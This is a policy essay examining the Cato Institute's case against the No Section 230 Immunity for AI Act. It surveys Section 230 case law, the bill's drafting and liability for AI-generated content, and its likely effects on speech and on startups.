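# The Cato Institute's case against the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

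## What Section 230 does and what the bill would have changed

The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993) was a United States Senate bill that would have removed Section 230's protection in lawsuits over generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images, audio or video. Section 230 is a 1996 law under which courts generally may not treat an online service as the publisher of what other people post there. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the bill on 14 June 2023. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, opposed removing this protection on grounds of liability, speech and innovation. The bill never became law, but the dispute over who is responsible for an AI system's output continues.

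### The problem Congress was trying to solve

American defamation law treats publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper that repeats a libel (a defamatory statement in writing) is liable as if it had made the statement itself, while a bookshop or newsstand is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that it was selling defamatory material. In the early 1990s it was unclear whether an online service was more like a publisher or a distributor.

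The Southern District of New York gave one answer in *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991). CompuServe, an early online service, carried a daily newsletter on broadcast journalism called Rumorville. One outside firm wrote the newsletter and another managed the forum where it appeared. CompuServe had no chance to read an issue before subscribers could. The makers of a rival product sued over several remarks, including one that called their product a "new start-up scam". The court ruled for CompuServe without a trial because it was a distributor and had no reason to know of the statements.

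Prodigy, a competitor, fared worse before a New York trial court in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). A user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" board had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president of fraud. Prodigy marketed itself as a family service, with content guidelines, software that screened posts for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. It pointed out that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand. The judge still held that it was a publisher, because it had made a "conscious choice" to gain the benefits of editorial control. The judge thought the market would answer the fear that other networks would now stop moderating, by rewarding those that kept moderating and accepted the added risk.

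So a service that reviewed none of its users' posts was legally safer than one that tried to moderate them. Inserra (2026) calls this the "moderator's dilemma" in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, a Cato paper on the law in general. In response, Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote the amendment that became Section 230. Brannon and Holmes (2024) note in *Section 230*, their overview for the Congressional Research Service, that Congress's report on the final text named overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one of the section's specific purposes.

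### Hosting, removing and the exceptions

Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, has two main provisions. Paragraph (c)(1), which covers hosting, bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" (a broad term for websites, platforms and other online services) as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Paragraph (c)(2) covers removal. Part (A) protects a service that voluntarily and in good faith takes down material it considers objectionable, and part (B) protects companies that supply others with filtering tools.

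Most of the protection comes from (c)(1). *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) arose after someone posted advertisements on AOL that offered offensive T-shirts and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran argued that AOL was liable at least as a distributor, because it knew about the posts once he complained. A federal appeals court disagreed, and other courts largely followed it, so a complaint from the victim does not by itself end a service's immunity. According to Brannon and Holmes, courts also apply (c)(1) to decisions to take content down, which helps defendants because (c)(1), unlike (c)(2), does not require good faith.

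Subsection (e) lists the exceptions to this immunity. Section 230 does not protect a service from federal criminal law, communications privacy law, or intellectual property law, so copyright suits can proceed. In 2018, Congress added an exception for certain sex-trafficking claims. Other state laws apply only to the extent that they are consistent with Section 230.

Courts sort claims under (c)(1) with a three-part test, commonly cited to the Ninth Circuit's *Barnes v. Yahoo, Inc.* (2009). Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had put up fake Yahoo profiles of her, with nude photographs and her contact details at work. A Yahoo executive promised to see to their removal, and for about two months nothing happened. The immunity applies only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

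- Is the defendant a provider or user of an interactive computer service?
- Does the claim treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker?
- Did another "information content provider" supply the information?

The court rejected Barnes's negligence claim because removing posts is something publishers do, but it let her pursue a claim over the broken promise. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2009) explained, the judges revised the opinion that June and deleted a passage suggesting that Section 230 alone could not justify granting a motion to dismiss. A defendant files such a motion to end a case before the costly exchange of evidence, and ending a case that early is much of the immunity's value.

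For AI products, it is hard to decide who supplied the information. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of it, and a company can merely host one sentence and be a content provider for the next. Courts have read "in part" more narrowly than its literal meaning, which might cover any website that corrects a comma. In a 2008 case against Roommates.com, which the Digital Media Law Project quotes, the Ninth Circuit took "development" to mean "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness". The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that the site kept its immunity for an open text box where people described the roommate they wanted, even if some answers helped others to discriminate, but had none for search and email systems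 it had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

### The text of the bill

The U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023) would have added a short exception to subsection (e) of Section 230 and a short definition to go with it. The exception uses the same opening words as the 2018 sex-trafficking amendment. But that amendment covers conduct that violates particular trafficking and prostitution laws, while the bill's exception would have covered any kind of claim if the underlying conduct involved generative AI.

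The bill covers claims against "the provider" of an interactive computer service and would have left Section 230's protection for users in place. In December 2023 ten organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and TechFreedom, objected to this in a letter to Senate leaders, the R Street Institute's *S. 1993 Coalition Letter* (2023). They feared that someone who manipulated ChatGPT into defaming a person could repost the result with immunity while OpenAI faced the suit. That seems doubtful, because a court could well find that the user was partly responsible for creating the statement and so had no immunity.

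The exception covers civil claims and criminal charges under federal or state law. Section 230 already gave no immunity from federal criminal charges, so in practice the bill would have affected only civil suits and state prosecutions.

The bill would have removed immunity when the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the service. "Provision" covers a company that offers the public a chatbot or an image generator. "Use" is broader, and the Congressional Research Service noted that it would remove immunity where a provider had merely used generative AI. In either case, the service itself must have used or provided the AI. If someone makes a fake video with one company's software and posts it on another company's network, the network has neither used nor provided the software, so (c)(1) would still have protected it unless its own AI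 played some other part.

The bill defines generative AI as an artificial intelligence system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. A system with this capability meets the definition even if it did not use it in the case at hand. The bill does not define "artificial intelligence system" or "novel".

For claims within the exception, a service would lose (c)(1) and the protection for filtering tools in (c)(2)(B). It would keep only (c)(2)(A), which protects good-faith removal. The R Street coalition letter called that a poor substitute, because good faith depends on the facts of each case and a defendant can seldom establish it on a motion to dismiss.

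The bill would have removed a defence without creating a new claim, so it would not by itself have made any company liable. The Congressional Research Service stresses that where Section 230 does not apply, plaintiffs must still prove their case under the law they are suing under, and the First Amendment may still protect the defendant. Both critics and supporters of the bill tended to blur the difference between losing immunity and being liable.

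### What the sponsors wanted

The sponsors' announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), presented the bill as a clarification. It gave the example of deepfakes, lifelike false images of real people, which could ruin someone over words they never said, and argued that companies "complicit in this process" should answer in court. Hawley said that victims "deserve their day in court" and that Congress must not repeat with generative AI the mistake it made with Big Tech. Blumenthal wanted AI companies to take responsibility for business decisions while they were still developing their products. Hawley later took the bill to the Senate floor, where it was blocked. He argued that it only made huge companies "liable like any other company", according to his office's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents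 to Hold Big Tech Accountable*.

It was uncertain whether the law needed clarifying. Cox and Wyden had already said that Section 230 does not cover what a chatbot composes, but others disagreed, and no court had ruled on the question. "We don't know if this would even be necessary," Jeff Kosseff, a law professor who wrote a history of Section 230, told Gizmodo.

### The complaint about breadth

The announcement referred to stripping immunity from "AI companies", a term that does not appear in the bill. This mismatch drew the most detailed criticism. The drafting argument came from other opponents of the bill, not from Cato, which did not sign the coalition letter.

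NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, warned in *Lawmakers' Rush to Introduce AI Regulation Produces Poorly Drafted Legislation* that the bill would endanger autocorrect, content recommendations and search engines. It also called the bill's definition of generative AI circular, but only after shortening it to a system that "generates [media]", which omits the requirements that the media be novel and based on a prompt. The technology site Techdirt gave a better example in *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*. Courts have held that Section 230 protects the snippets Google uses to summarise other people's pages. The bill would remove that protection when generative AI writes the summaries, or when it helps users of a social network phrase their posts. Techdirt expected Google still to win most of these suits, because it would not have known that a summary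 was false, but only after a longer and more expensive fight that a start-up might be unable to afford.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, listed everyday cases in *10 Favorite Tools the Blumenthal-Hawley AI Bill Would Destroy*. In one, somebody writes a libel about Taylor Swift and has the writing assistant Grammarly edit it, and Swift could then sue Grammarly. That is a fair reading of the bill. Elsewhere, R Street claims that a company would be liable, which goes further than saying it could be sued. For example, it says Google would be liable for tax fraud because its Gemini model corrected the grammar in a tax cheat's documents. Fraud generally requires knowledge or intent, and the bill would not have changed that.

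The bill would have removed immunity only where the AI was involved in the conduct behind the particular claim. A post that someone typed unaided, on a network that happens to offer a writing tool, should therefore have stayed protected. The text does not quite support the R Street coalition letter's claim that a platform offering any AI tool could lose its immunity for virtually everything its users post. The letter is more persuasive about litigation, because a network often cannot tell whether a user wrote a post with its tool, and a plaintiff who plausibly alleged this might survive a motion to dismiss on that allegation alone. The letter is also right that nothing in the bill requires the AI to have contributed to what made the content unlawful. Proskauer, a law firm with no evident stake in the debate, also thought the wording could cover any service with generative AI built into it,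 perhaps beyond what the drafters intended.

### A polished post and an invented claim

Suppose a social network user drafts a post falsely claiming that a local dentist was convicted of insurance fraud. At the user's request, the network's built-in AI tool corrects the grammar and tightens the sentences, and the user posts the result. The dentist sues the network for defamation.

Under current law, the network probably gets the case dismissed early. It is an interactive computer service, and a defamation claim treats it as a publisher. The accusation came from the user, and the tool changed only the wording. The opinion in *Barnes* describes a publisher as someone who "perhaps edits" a submission "for style or technical fluency", and in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, which the Congressional Research Service discusses, Google kept its immunity after its software removed spaces and altered the font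 in other people's text. Rewriting sentences goes further than that, so the outcome is not certain. The outcome would change if the user had written only that the dentist overcharges and the tool had added the conviction. *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026), a briefing by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, places such blends of user and AI input in a grey area and would leave them to the courts.

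Under the bill, (c)(1) would very likely not protect the network in the first version of the case either, because the network provided generative AI and the post went through it. Its lawyers could argue that the relevant conduct was hosting the post, not polishing it, but the bill's word "involves" is loose. The bill would keep the protection for removing content, but that would not help a network that left the post up. The dentist would still have to prove that the statement was false and defamatory and that the network was legally at fault. The two sides would again argue, as in 1991 and 1995, over whether an online service is more like a newsstand or a newspaper. The user could be sued with or without the bill.

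Now suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether the dentist is any good, and it replies that she has a fraud conviction, which no one had ever alleged. EFF, which signed the letter against the bill, holds that Section 230 does not protect a company when its AI tool fabricates harmful content. The Congressional Research Service thought a court could regard such a claim as new information created by the provider, but it also set out the contrary argument that a chatbot only rearranges what other people have written. Defendants have shown little interest in testing the question. A commentator told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, a chatbot company facing a lawsuit, had not raised Section 230. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in its *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), found that many of the first suits over conversational AI rest on legal theories that do not depend on Section 230.

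Section 230 probably doesn't protect a company whose AI invents a conviction, and the bill would mostly have made that certain. The bill would have had a larger effect in cases where a user wrote the falsehood and the company's AI only polished the post.

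## Cato on who is responsible for what an AI produces

Cato's scholars have written much more about Section 230 and AI in general than about the bill. Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy fellow at Cato, commented on the bill for an article of 10 December 2023 in the Daily Caller, a conservative news site. Cohen (2023), in *The Senate Is Considering An AI Bill*, paraphrased her as saying that limiting protection for AI-generated content could leave AI systems drawing on a narrower range of information. Cohen quoted her directly on the "legal certainty" that Section 230 gives platforms when they carry controversial posts by users. Neither the paraphrase nor the quotation addresses who should be responsible for what an AI writes.

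Huddleston returned to the subject in *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice*, an article in volume 32 of the *George Mason Law Review* that is mostly about recommendation algorithms. It mentions the bill once, without naming it, as a sign that Congress is more likely to narrow Section 230 than to protect it, and leaves the full question of generative AI for later. Inserra's paper, which Cato published on 26 February 2026 as Policy Analysis 1013, has a short section on AI but does not name the bill. Cato also held a day-long conference in 2026, *Section 230 at 30*, with one panel partly on AI. Most of the speakers were outside guests, whose views are not necessarily Cato's.

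The liability case against the bill therefore has to be pieced together from writing on the general question. It goes roughly like this:

- The person who speaks unlawfully should answer for it, and the service that carried the speech should not.
- An AI system's output derives from what other people wrote and from a user's prompt, much as a page of search results does.
- A rule that excludes all generative AI from Section 230 would therefore punish some services for other people's speech.

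Inserra himself holds the view about speakers. He attributes the comparison with search to "some people" and calls it logically consistent, but does not adopt it. The clearest attack on a blanket exclusion came from Jess Miers, a law professor and guest at the conference.

### Finding a speaker to hold responsible

Inserra says the promise of Section 230 is that people are liable for their own unlawful speech while society benefits from the platforms that carry speech. Many harmful posts are anonymous, so to help plaintiffs sue, he suggests a national standard for identifying the posters, based on New Jersey's *Dendrite* test. A plaintiff would have to notify the anonymous speaker, point to specific statements and produce evidence for each element of the claim. The court would then weigh the speaker's First Amendment rights against the plaintiff's need for the name.

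None of this would help the dentist whom a chatbot falsely described as convicted of fraud. The patient only asked an ordinary question, and there is no anonymous author to identify, so if the company were also immune, the dentist could sue no one. The law professor Eugene Volokh raised this objection in 2023. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* quotes him as saying that immunity for an AI's libels would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone".

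A chatbot cannot pay damages, which is one problem with calling it the speaker. Miers, who teaches at the University of Akron, also thinks the idea is wrong. She told Reason that chatbots are "tightly controlled, expressive systems reflecting the intentions of their developers". At Cato's conference, she spoke of the many "human, intentional decisions" that go into training a chatbot, according to Medill on the Hill's *As Section 230 turns 30, AI emerges as new fault line* (2026).

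The principle that speakers should answer for their speech helps AI companies when the user is trying to do harm. Someone who works around a chatbot's safeguards to make it produce a libel, and then posts it, is a speaker in any ordinary sense. Miers finds it hard to justify holding the company liable in that case if its safeguards were reasonable. Eric Goldman, another law professor who spoke at the conference, has suggested that the law might end up treating the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators". Responsibility under this principle therefore varies from one output to the next, which is a fair argument against excluding all generative AI from Section 230 and an equally good one against protecting all of it.

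### The comparison with search engines

AI tools work only because developers trained them on other people's writing. Inserra calls a chatbot's answer "essentially a complex summary of previous knowledge", which supports the comparison with search engines. The main precedent for that comparison is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*. A Google result for Colin O'Kroley's name ran together two neighbouring entries in a list of Texas cases, so that he seemed to have been involved in a case of indecency with a child. Nobody had written that about him. The Sixth Circuit still held that Section 230 protected Google, because the text in the snippet came from somebody else's page. The case is a better precedent for AI companies than it might look, because Google's excerpting created the false impression.

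The statute also gives the comparison some support, because it defines an interactive computer service to include providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a summary is a kind of digest. But this addresses only one of the three parts of the *Barnes* test. The company must also show that another information content provider supplied the information.

At the 2023 oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendation of terrorist videos, Justice Neil Gorsuch used the same statutory words to distinguish AI output. He said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, that this "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that it is not protected. *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, took him to mean that Section 230 likely would not cover generative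 AI. This was one justice's remark during argument, and the Court disposed of the case without ruling on Section 230.

How well the comparison holds depends on the output. If a search engine's AI summary repeats a false sentence from a page it links to, the case is close to *O'Kroley*, and the victim can still sue whoever wrote the page. There is no such page when the AI invents a criminal conviction. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* reports the argument that a model sometimes distorts its sources when it paraphrases them, which makes it harder for the company to say that it merely hosts other people's content. Drawing on other people's writing also cannot be enough on its own to make the output their content, since a reporter's article is still the reporter's even though it draws on things the reporter has read.

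Inserra cites a single source for both the summary argument and *O'Kroley*, Miers's Techdirt article *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). Miers was replying to Perault's *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (2023), which argued that generative AI products would not get the protection that earlier technologies enjoyed. She has since told Reason that chatbots "don't merely 'remix' third-party content" and that their providers are at least partial creators, which puts them outside Section 230. She seems to have given up the search-engine comparison for which Inserra relies on her, at least for chatbots.

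### What the law's authors think

Cox and Wyden never accepted the comparison. Cox told the *Washington Post* in 2023 that to be protected by Section 230 a provider "must not have contributed to the creation or development of the content at issue", and that the law will be no defence when ChatGPT creates something unlawful. Wyden told the same paper that this was not "a particularly close call". In his view Section 230 protects sites that host and organise their users' speech and has nothing to do with a company's own products. Three years later he again said, by video at Cato's conference, that the law did not originally apply to generative AI, according to Medill on the Hill.

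Huddleston writes that Section 230's two authors have not clearly stated whether the law fully covers what services such as ChatGPT create. This is hard to reconcile with their statements, or with her footnote, which cites Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn't protect AI chatbots*. Inserra accepts that both men have said the law does not apply.

Legislators' later statements do not bind courts, which interpret the text that Congress enacted. Still, neither Wyden nor Cox is hostile to Section 230, and Cox had no obvious reason to want AI companies exposed to liability. Wyden and Cox (2023), an opinion piece in Fortune, ends with an author note that lists Cox as a director of NetChoice, the trade association that opposed the bill. A person can consistently believe that Section 230 does not cover ChatGPT and that this bill was a bad one.

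### Where a platform's own contribution begins

Courts were deciding what counts as a platform's own content long before chatbots existed. Inserra reads the Roommates.com case as separating the site's own speech (its compulsory questions and ready-made answers) from what users typed in the open text box. A chatbot's answer fits neither category exactly, because the company did not write it in advance, as Roommates.com wrote its menus, and the user did not write it either. The Ninth Circuit's material contribution standard is more useful. In the dentist's case, the statement is defamatory because of the invention, which came from the company's product. If a user supplies the lie and the AI only tidies it up, the same standard favours the company.

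*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) was about a Snapchat filter that recorded how fast a user was moving and appeared to reward fast driving. After a fatal crash, the Ninth Circuit let a negligent design claim go ahead because it stood "independently of the content" that users made with the filter. Some supporters of Section 230 worry about the ruling's consequences. Goldman asked whether YouTube would keep its immunity if it created a category for "urbexing", the exploration of abandoned buildings, and someone alleged that the category encouraged trespassing.

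Inserra prefers to explain the decision by saying that Snapchat partly created the content because its filter changed the finished picture. On that reading, the case does not threaten categories or recommendations, which add nothing to a user's post. The choice of explanation makes little difference for chatbots, because a plaintiff could attack the product's design under the court's reasoning, and under Inserra's the company helped create the words.

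Both Cato scholars worry most about the decision in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A girl died after attempting the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they lose consciousness. Her family sued, saying that TikTok's algorithm had shown it to her. The Third Circuit held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not bar the suit. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided earlier that year, in which the Supreme Court majority described a platform's choice of posts as expression that the First Amendment protects.

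Inserra objects that the danger came from a video that a user made. If a service loses its immunity for any curation, he argues, search engines and online marketplaces cannot safely organise anything. Huddleston adds that the ruling narrows Section 230 wherever the First Amendment applies, and contrasts it with *Force v. Facebook*, in which the Second Circuit held that Section 230 covers recommendation algorithms.

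She then argues that if recommendations lose their immunity, AI products are unlikely to have any, because language models gather a lot of information and respond with what she calls "a form of recommendation". That seems right, but even if the Second Circuit is correct about Facebook and recommendations keep their immunity, a chatbot could still fall outside the law, because it writes new sentences while a feed passes on what other people made.

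*Anderson* also exposes a difficulty in defending AI companies under both the First Amendment and Section 230. The more their defenders describe a chatbot's answers as the developer's own expression under the First Amendment, the harder it becomes to attribute those answers to someone else under Section 230. For curation there is a good reply, and Inserra's objection to *Anderson* comes close to it: a newspaper that prints a reader's letter makes an editorial choice but has not written the letter. That reply does not apply when a chatbot composes an answer, because the chatbot is not passing on something another person wrote.

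### Inserra's concession and his test

Inserra does not expect the search-engine comparison to win in court. He thinks it "highly likely" that a significant share of judges will see generative AI as helping to create content, and remarks that the word "generative" itself suggests this. He writes that the opposite view is unlikely to prevail quickly, and that even if it did prevail, the industry would first have to pay for years of litigation. He concludes that generative AI may need legal protections of its own, which makes his argument mainly about what Congress should do next rather than what Section 230 means.

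Another passage in Inserra's paper supports a test that would be harder on AI companies if applied to generative AI, though he does not apply it that way himself. Cox had proposed that Congress define when a platform develops content, and Inserra supports a narrow version of this. A sepia or black-and-white photo filter would keep its protection because it does not meaningfully create anything. Platform tools that add "words, images, or substantial graphics" could count as partial creation and would fall outside Section 230. Tools that rank, organise or moderate content would stay protected.

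An image generator fails the test because the user supplies a sentence and the tool supplies the picture. An editing tool also fails if it puts a man into a photograph of a riot he never attended. AI that corrects the colour balance passes, because it does the same kind of work as an older sepia filter. Enlarging a blurred face is a harder case because the software makes up detail that the original lacked, and a court might consider whether the result looks like a different person.

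A chatbot's text answer consists entirely of added words, so it falls outside Section 230's protection under this test. The test would seem to exclude a shopping site's AI summary of customer reviews as well, since the summary also adds words, even though the search-engine comparison would protect it.

A tool that polishes a user's post is a problem for Inserra's test. Rewriting a sentence adds words, so the test, read literally, would remove protection that the network probably has today. He probably does not intend this. In discussing Roommates.com, he says that a platform that inserts its own words into a user's content can be liable "for those words", and the accusation in the polished post was the user's.

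On this reading, Inserra's test and the bill give the same result for chatbots and image generators. They differ on colour correction and polishing, because the bill's result depends only on whether the conduct involved generative AI, while his depends on what the tool added. He is not sure that Congress should enact any such test, though, since a narrow amendment could grow into a broad one.

### What the bill changes if chatbots were never covered

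If Cox and Wyden are right, the bill would have taken very little protection from a company whose chatbot invents a libel. Techdirt teased the sponsors by asking why they wrote the bill if Section 230 did not apply to AI companies. A kinder explanation is that Congress can reasonably settle a question before the courts do. That would have spared plaintiffs an argument over immunity, though they would still have had to win on the merits. Stanford HAI notes that the companies in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a companion case to *Gonzalez*, escaped liability partly because it was difficult to determine whether they knew that terrorists were using their platforms for the attack in question. Plaintiffs suing over a chatbot's answer may well have similar trouble, because the chatbot's maker seldom knows of an answer before the user reads it.

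The same point weakens the liability argument against the bill, because the less Section 230 covers, the less the bill could take away. The remaining objection is about the cases in between. Miers put it best at the conference, when she warned that a blanket rule could reach long-standing practices such as ranking, sorting and editing other people's content. The sponsors worded the bill so loosely that her fear is reasonable wherever a service uses generative AI to do those things. A blanket rule would also stop courts from working out the boundary case by case. Inserra praises that process when he writes about social media, but he thinks it would be too slow and expensive for AI companies.

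Miers wants a new immunity "tailored specifically to generative AI and its mixed authorship dynamics". She did not spell out its terms to Reason, but her example suggests it might depend on whether the company had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them. Inserra more vaguely asks policymakers to consider how Section 230 "or a similar framework" could support AI, and does not say what a victim would have to prove or whom the victim could sue.

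An immunity built on Miers's example would at least meet Volokh's objection, because the user who defeated the safeguards could still be sued. But judges can seldom decide on a motion to dismiss whether safeguards were reasonable, so a company might have to go through the exchange of evidence just to establish that it was immune. A simpler immunity would end more cases early, but it would leave people like the dentist with nobody to sue. *Sorry Sydney*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, opposes any immunity for language models, existing or new, because other people would bear the harms of a barely tested technology while the companies took the benefits.

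Huddleston would rather have the Supreme Court than Congress clarify the law, because she expects that legislators would narrow Section 230 if they revisited it. A separate statute for AI would not change the text of Section 230, but the same Congress would have to pass it.

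## Cato on the costs to speech and innovation

Cato's scholars also predict that, without immunity, services would face more lawsuits and remove lawful speech, and that small companies would suffer more than large ones. Both predictions come from their general writing on Section 230. The coalition letter of December 2023 applied similar arguments to the bill itself, warning that it "would threaten freedom of expression, content moderation, and innovation" (quoted in Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230*, 2023).

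### Why services remove lawful speech

A service that hosts millions of posts cannot have a lawyer read each one, so it has to act on suspicion. It may face a lawsuit if it leaves up an unlawful post, but it loses almost nothing by removing a lawful one, because it earns very little from any single post. Inserra argues that companies with limited staff will therefore err on the side of removal, or drop the feature that creates the risk. Users then lose posts in the grey area around unlawful material, such as academic, satirical or critical discussion of a harmful subject. He expects, for instance, that a law aimed at platforms where drug sales occur would also lead to the removal of material about recovery from addiction.

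Courts reasoned this way long before Cato did. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court held that the authorities could not punish a bookseller for an obscene book without showing that he knew its contents, because liability without that knowledge would lead booksellers to stock fewer lawful books. The *Zeran* court applied the same reasoning to online services, which it said "might choose to severely restrict the number and type of messages posted".

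Inserra sees this danger in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours to deal with complaints about intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The law has no penalty for false complaints, so he expects platforms to delete satire and lawful sexual material without examining it closely. His main evidence for the danger predates the law.

### What followed FOSTA-SESTA

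FOSTA-SESTA is the 2018 law that added the sex-trafficking exception to Section 230. Congress passed it largely in response to Backpage, a classified ad site whose adult section often advertised trafficked people, including minors. According to Inserra, platforms then took down sex education, information about legal sexual activity, and sex workers' warnings to one another about dangerous clients. Some sites closed. Huddleston also cites the loss of Craigslist's personal ads.

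Prosecutors and victims hardly used the law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked for cases under the law's aggravated offence, which covers site operators who promote the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly contribute to sex trafficking. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found one prosecution by March 2021, against the owner of cityxguide.com. One person had sued for $26 million in damages, and the court dismissed the case. Justice Department officials explained that the law was new and that racketeering and money laundering charges had already worked well against such sites. Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) reported that prosecutors had filed charges under the law only once, but a footnote in the audit mentions an earlier case under the basic offence, in which the judge acquitted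 the defendant on that charge.

The audit supports Inserra's point that the law was rarely used, but it did not measure how much lawful speech disappeared. It also covered only the section that created the new crime and a right to sue over it, so it did not count suits that the Section 230 exception allowed under older trafficking law. GAO found that many operators of commercial sex sites moved abroad, which made investigations harder. But federal authorities seized Backpage on 6 April 2018, five days before the law was enacted, so the effects of the two events are difficult to separate. Craigslist is a clearer example of the law's effect because it closed its personals section in March, after Congress passed the bill and before the seizure.

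The small number of prosecutions does not weaken the speech argument, because a law can frighten companies without producing many cases. It doesn't prove the argument either, since some of the sites that closed or left may have been the ones Congress meant to target.

### From hosted posts to written answers

FOSTA-SESTA affected companies that carried other people's words, and it created a crime with a maximum sentence of 25 years. The AI bill would have created no new crime, and many of the companies it covered use models that write the words themselves. Such a company cannot read every answer in advance, but it can retrain the model, filter its output or make it decline certain requests. Fear of lawsuits might therefore lead to a chatbot that refuses to discuss any named person, even when the facts are public and true. But a chatbot company sells answers, and its customers will notice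 constant refusals, while a social network loses little by deleting one post. The pressure to restrict too much is therefore probably weaker for chatbots than it was for hosts in 2018.

The bill would also affect different content than FOSTA-SESTA, which led services to remove material on the subject it attached liability to. Because the bill attached liability to a technology, a social network could remove its AI tool and still allow posts on any subject it had allowed before. The user who wanted help with a post about the dentist could still write it without the tool. That is a smaller loss, but it would matter to people writing in a second language.

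The bill could have done more damage to moderation. Discussing the *Anderson* decision, Huddleston warns of a new moderator's dilemma, in which services that would lose immunity for using algorithms rely more on human moderators, who are slower and can be traumatised by the work. The bill could have had a similar effect on moderation by language models. If a network used one to screen posts for defamation and it wrongly approved a post, the victim could argue that the claim "involves" the network's use of generative AI. This would recreate the *Stratton Oakmont* problem, because a network that screened nothing would keep its immunity. This may be the best speech argument against the bill, though neither Cato scholar applies it to the bill.

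Some AI companies have restricted their products while their immunity was in doubt. In November 2025 Character.AI, facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers, stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. That autumn Google withdrew its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website for trying out models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. Developers could still use the model by other means. Both companies faced pressures besides lawsuits, and people who favour liability would say that both restrictions were sensible. The restrictions were also much narrower than the mass removal of lawful speech that Inserra fears.

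### What a lawsuit costs

The innovation argument depends on when a case ends. Inserra writes that a motion to dismiss costs $15,000 to $40,000, and at most about $80,000, while a case that goes further can cost hundreds of thousands. These figures come from the January 2019 *Primer* on the value of Section 230 by Engine, a startup advocacy group.

| Stage of the case | Typical cost to the defendant |
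|---|---|
| Answering a threatening letter | up to about $3,000 |
| Motion to dismiss | $15,000 to $80,000 |
| Early request for judgment on undisputed facts | $15,000 to $150,000 or more |
| Through the full exchange of evidence | $100,000 to $500,000 or more |

Engine got the numbers by interviewing lawyers, but does not say how many it interviewed. Most of them could only guess at the cost of the last stage. In a later document, Engine said it had confirmed that the figures were still accurate in 2021. Each side normally pays its own lawyers even if it wins, so a startup facing a trial will almost always try to settle.

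The table shows how much each stage costs, not how much Section 230 saves. A company can get a weak case dismissed on other grounds without immunity, and immunity may not be enough to get a case dismissed if the plaintiff alleges that the company helped create the content. Engine complains that plaintiffs make this allegation even when it is false. The allegation is usually at least plausible against a chatbot company, so the bill would have cost such a company less than the table suggests.

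The costs, whatever their exact size, matter less to a large company. Inserra says that Meta or YouTube could pay for lawyers and compliance while a small rival could not, and that some large technology companies have been open to changing Section 230 for this reason. Huddleston expects small platforms either to sell to bigger ones or to stop hosting users' content. On the bill itself, Miers told Reason (2023) that the independent developers then offering products like ChatGPT were "likely unequipped to deal with an inundation of litigation". However, small companies have a little protection because plaintiffs have some reason to prefer defendants who can pay.

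Public Knowledge objects that a shield would shift the costs of AI to the public. It concedes that large companies can bear lawsuits more easily than small ones, but says this is true of most injury claims. A national restaurant chain can defend a food-poisoning case more easily than a small restaurant can, but nobody concludes that small restaurants should be immune from such cases. Perault had predicted that without protection companies would "narrow the scope and scale of deployment dramatically", and the group thought that would be good.

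The restaurant comparison works well for a chatbot that invents a fraud conviction. It works less well for a network whose AI corrects a user's grammar, because the user wrote the text, whereas a restaurant cooks the meals it serves. Public Knowledge was also writing at a time when ChatGPT "mostly" seemed "like a fun toy" to its author. It was willing to reconsider if the benefits became apparent and frivolous lawsuits seemed to be holding them back. The benefits are much easier to see now, but Engine's figures cannot show that frivolous lawsuits are holding AI back, because they are about suits over users' posts.

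Cistulli argues in *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, a comment in a University of Chicago law journal, that broad exceptions to Section 230 would burden startups disproportionately. Instead of immunity, she proposes duties that depend on the system's risk and the company's capacity, with room for supervised experiments.

### Two success rates

Inserra also reports that 28% of social media startups succeeded, compared with just under 8% of digital music startups. Section 230 protects social media startups, while digital music startups depend on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects a host only if it meets conditions such as taking down infringing material after a valid notice. Masnick (2019), in *Don't Shoot the Message Board*, calculated both rates from Crunchbase, a company database. Masnick founded Techdirt, and NetChoice co-published the report.

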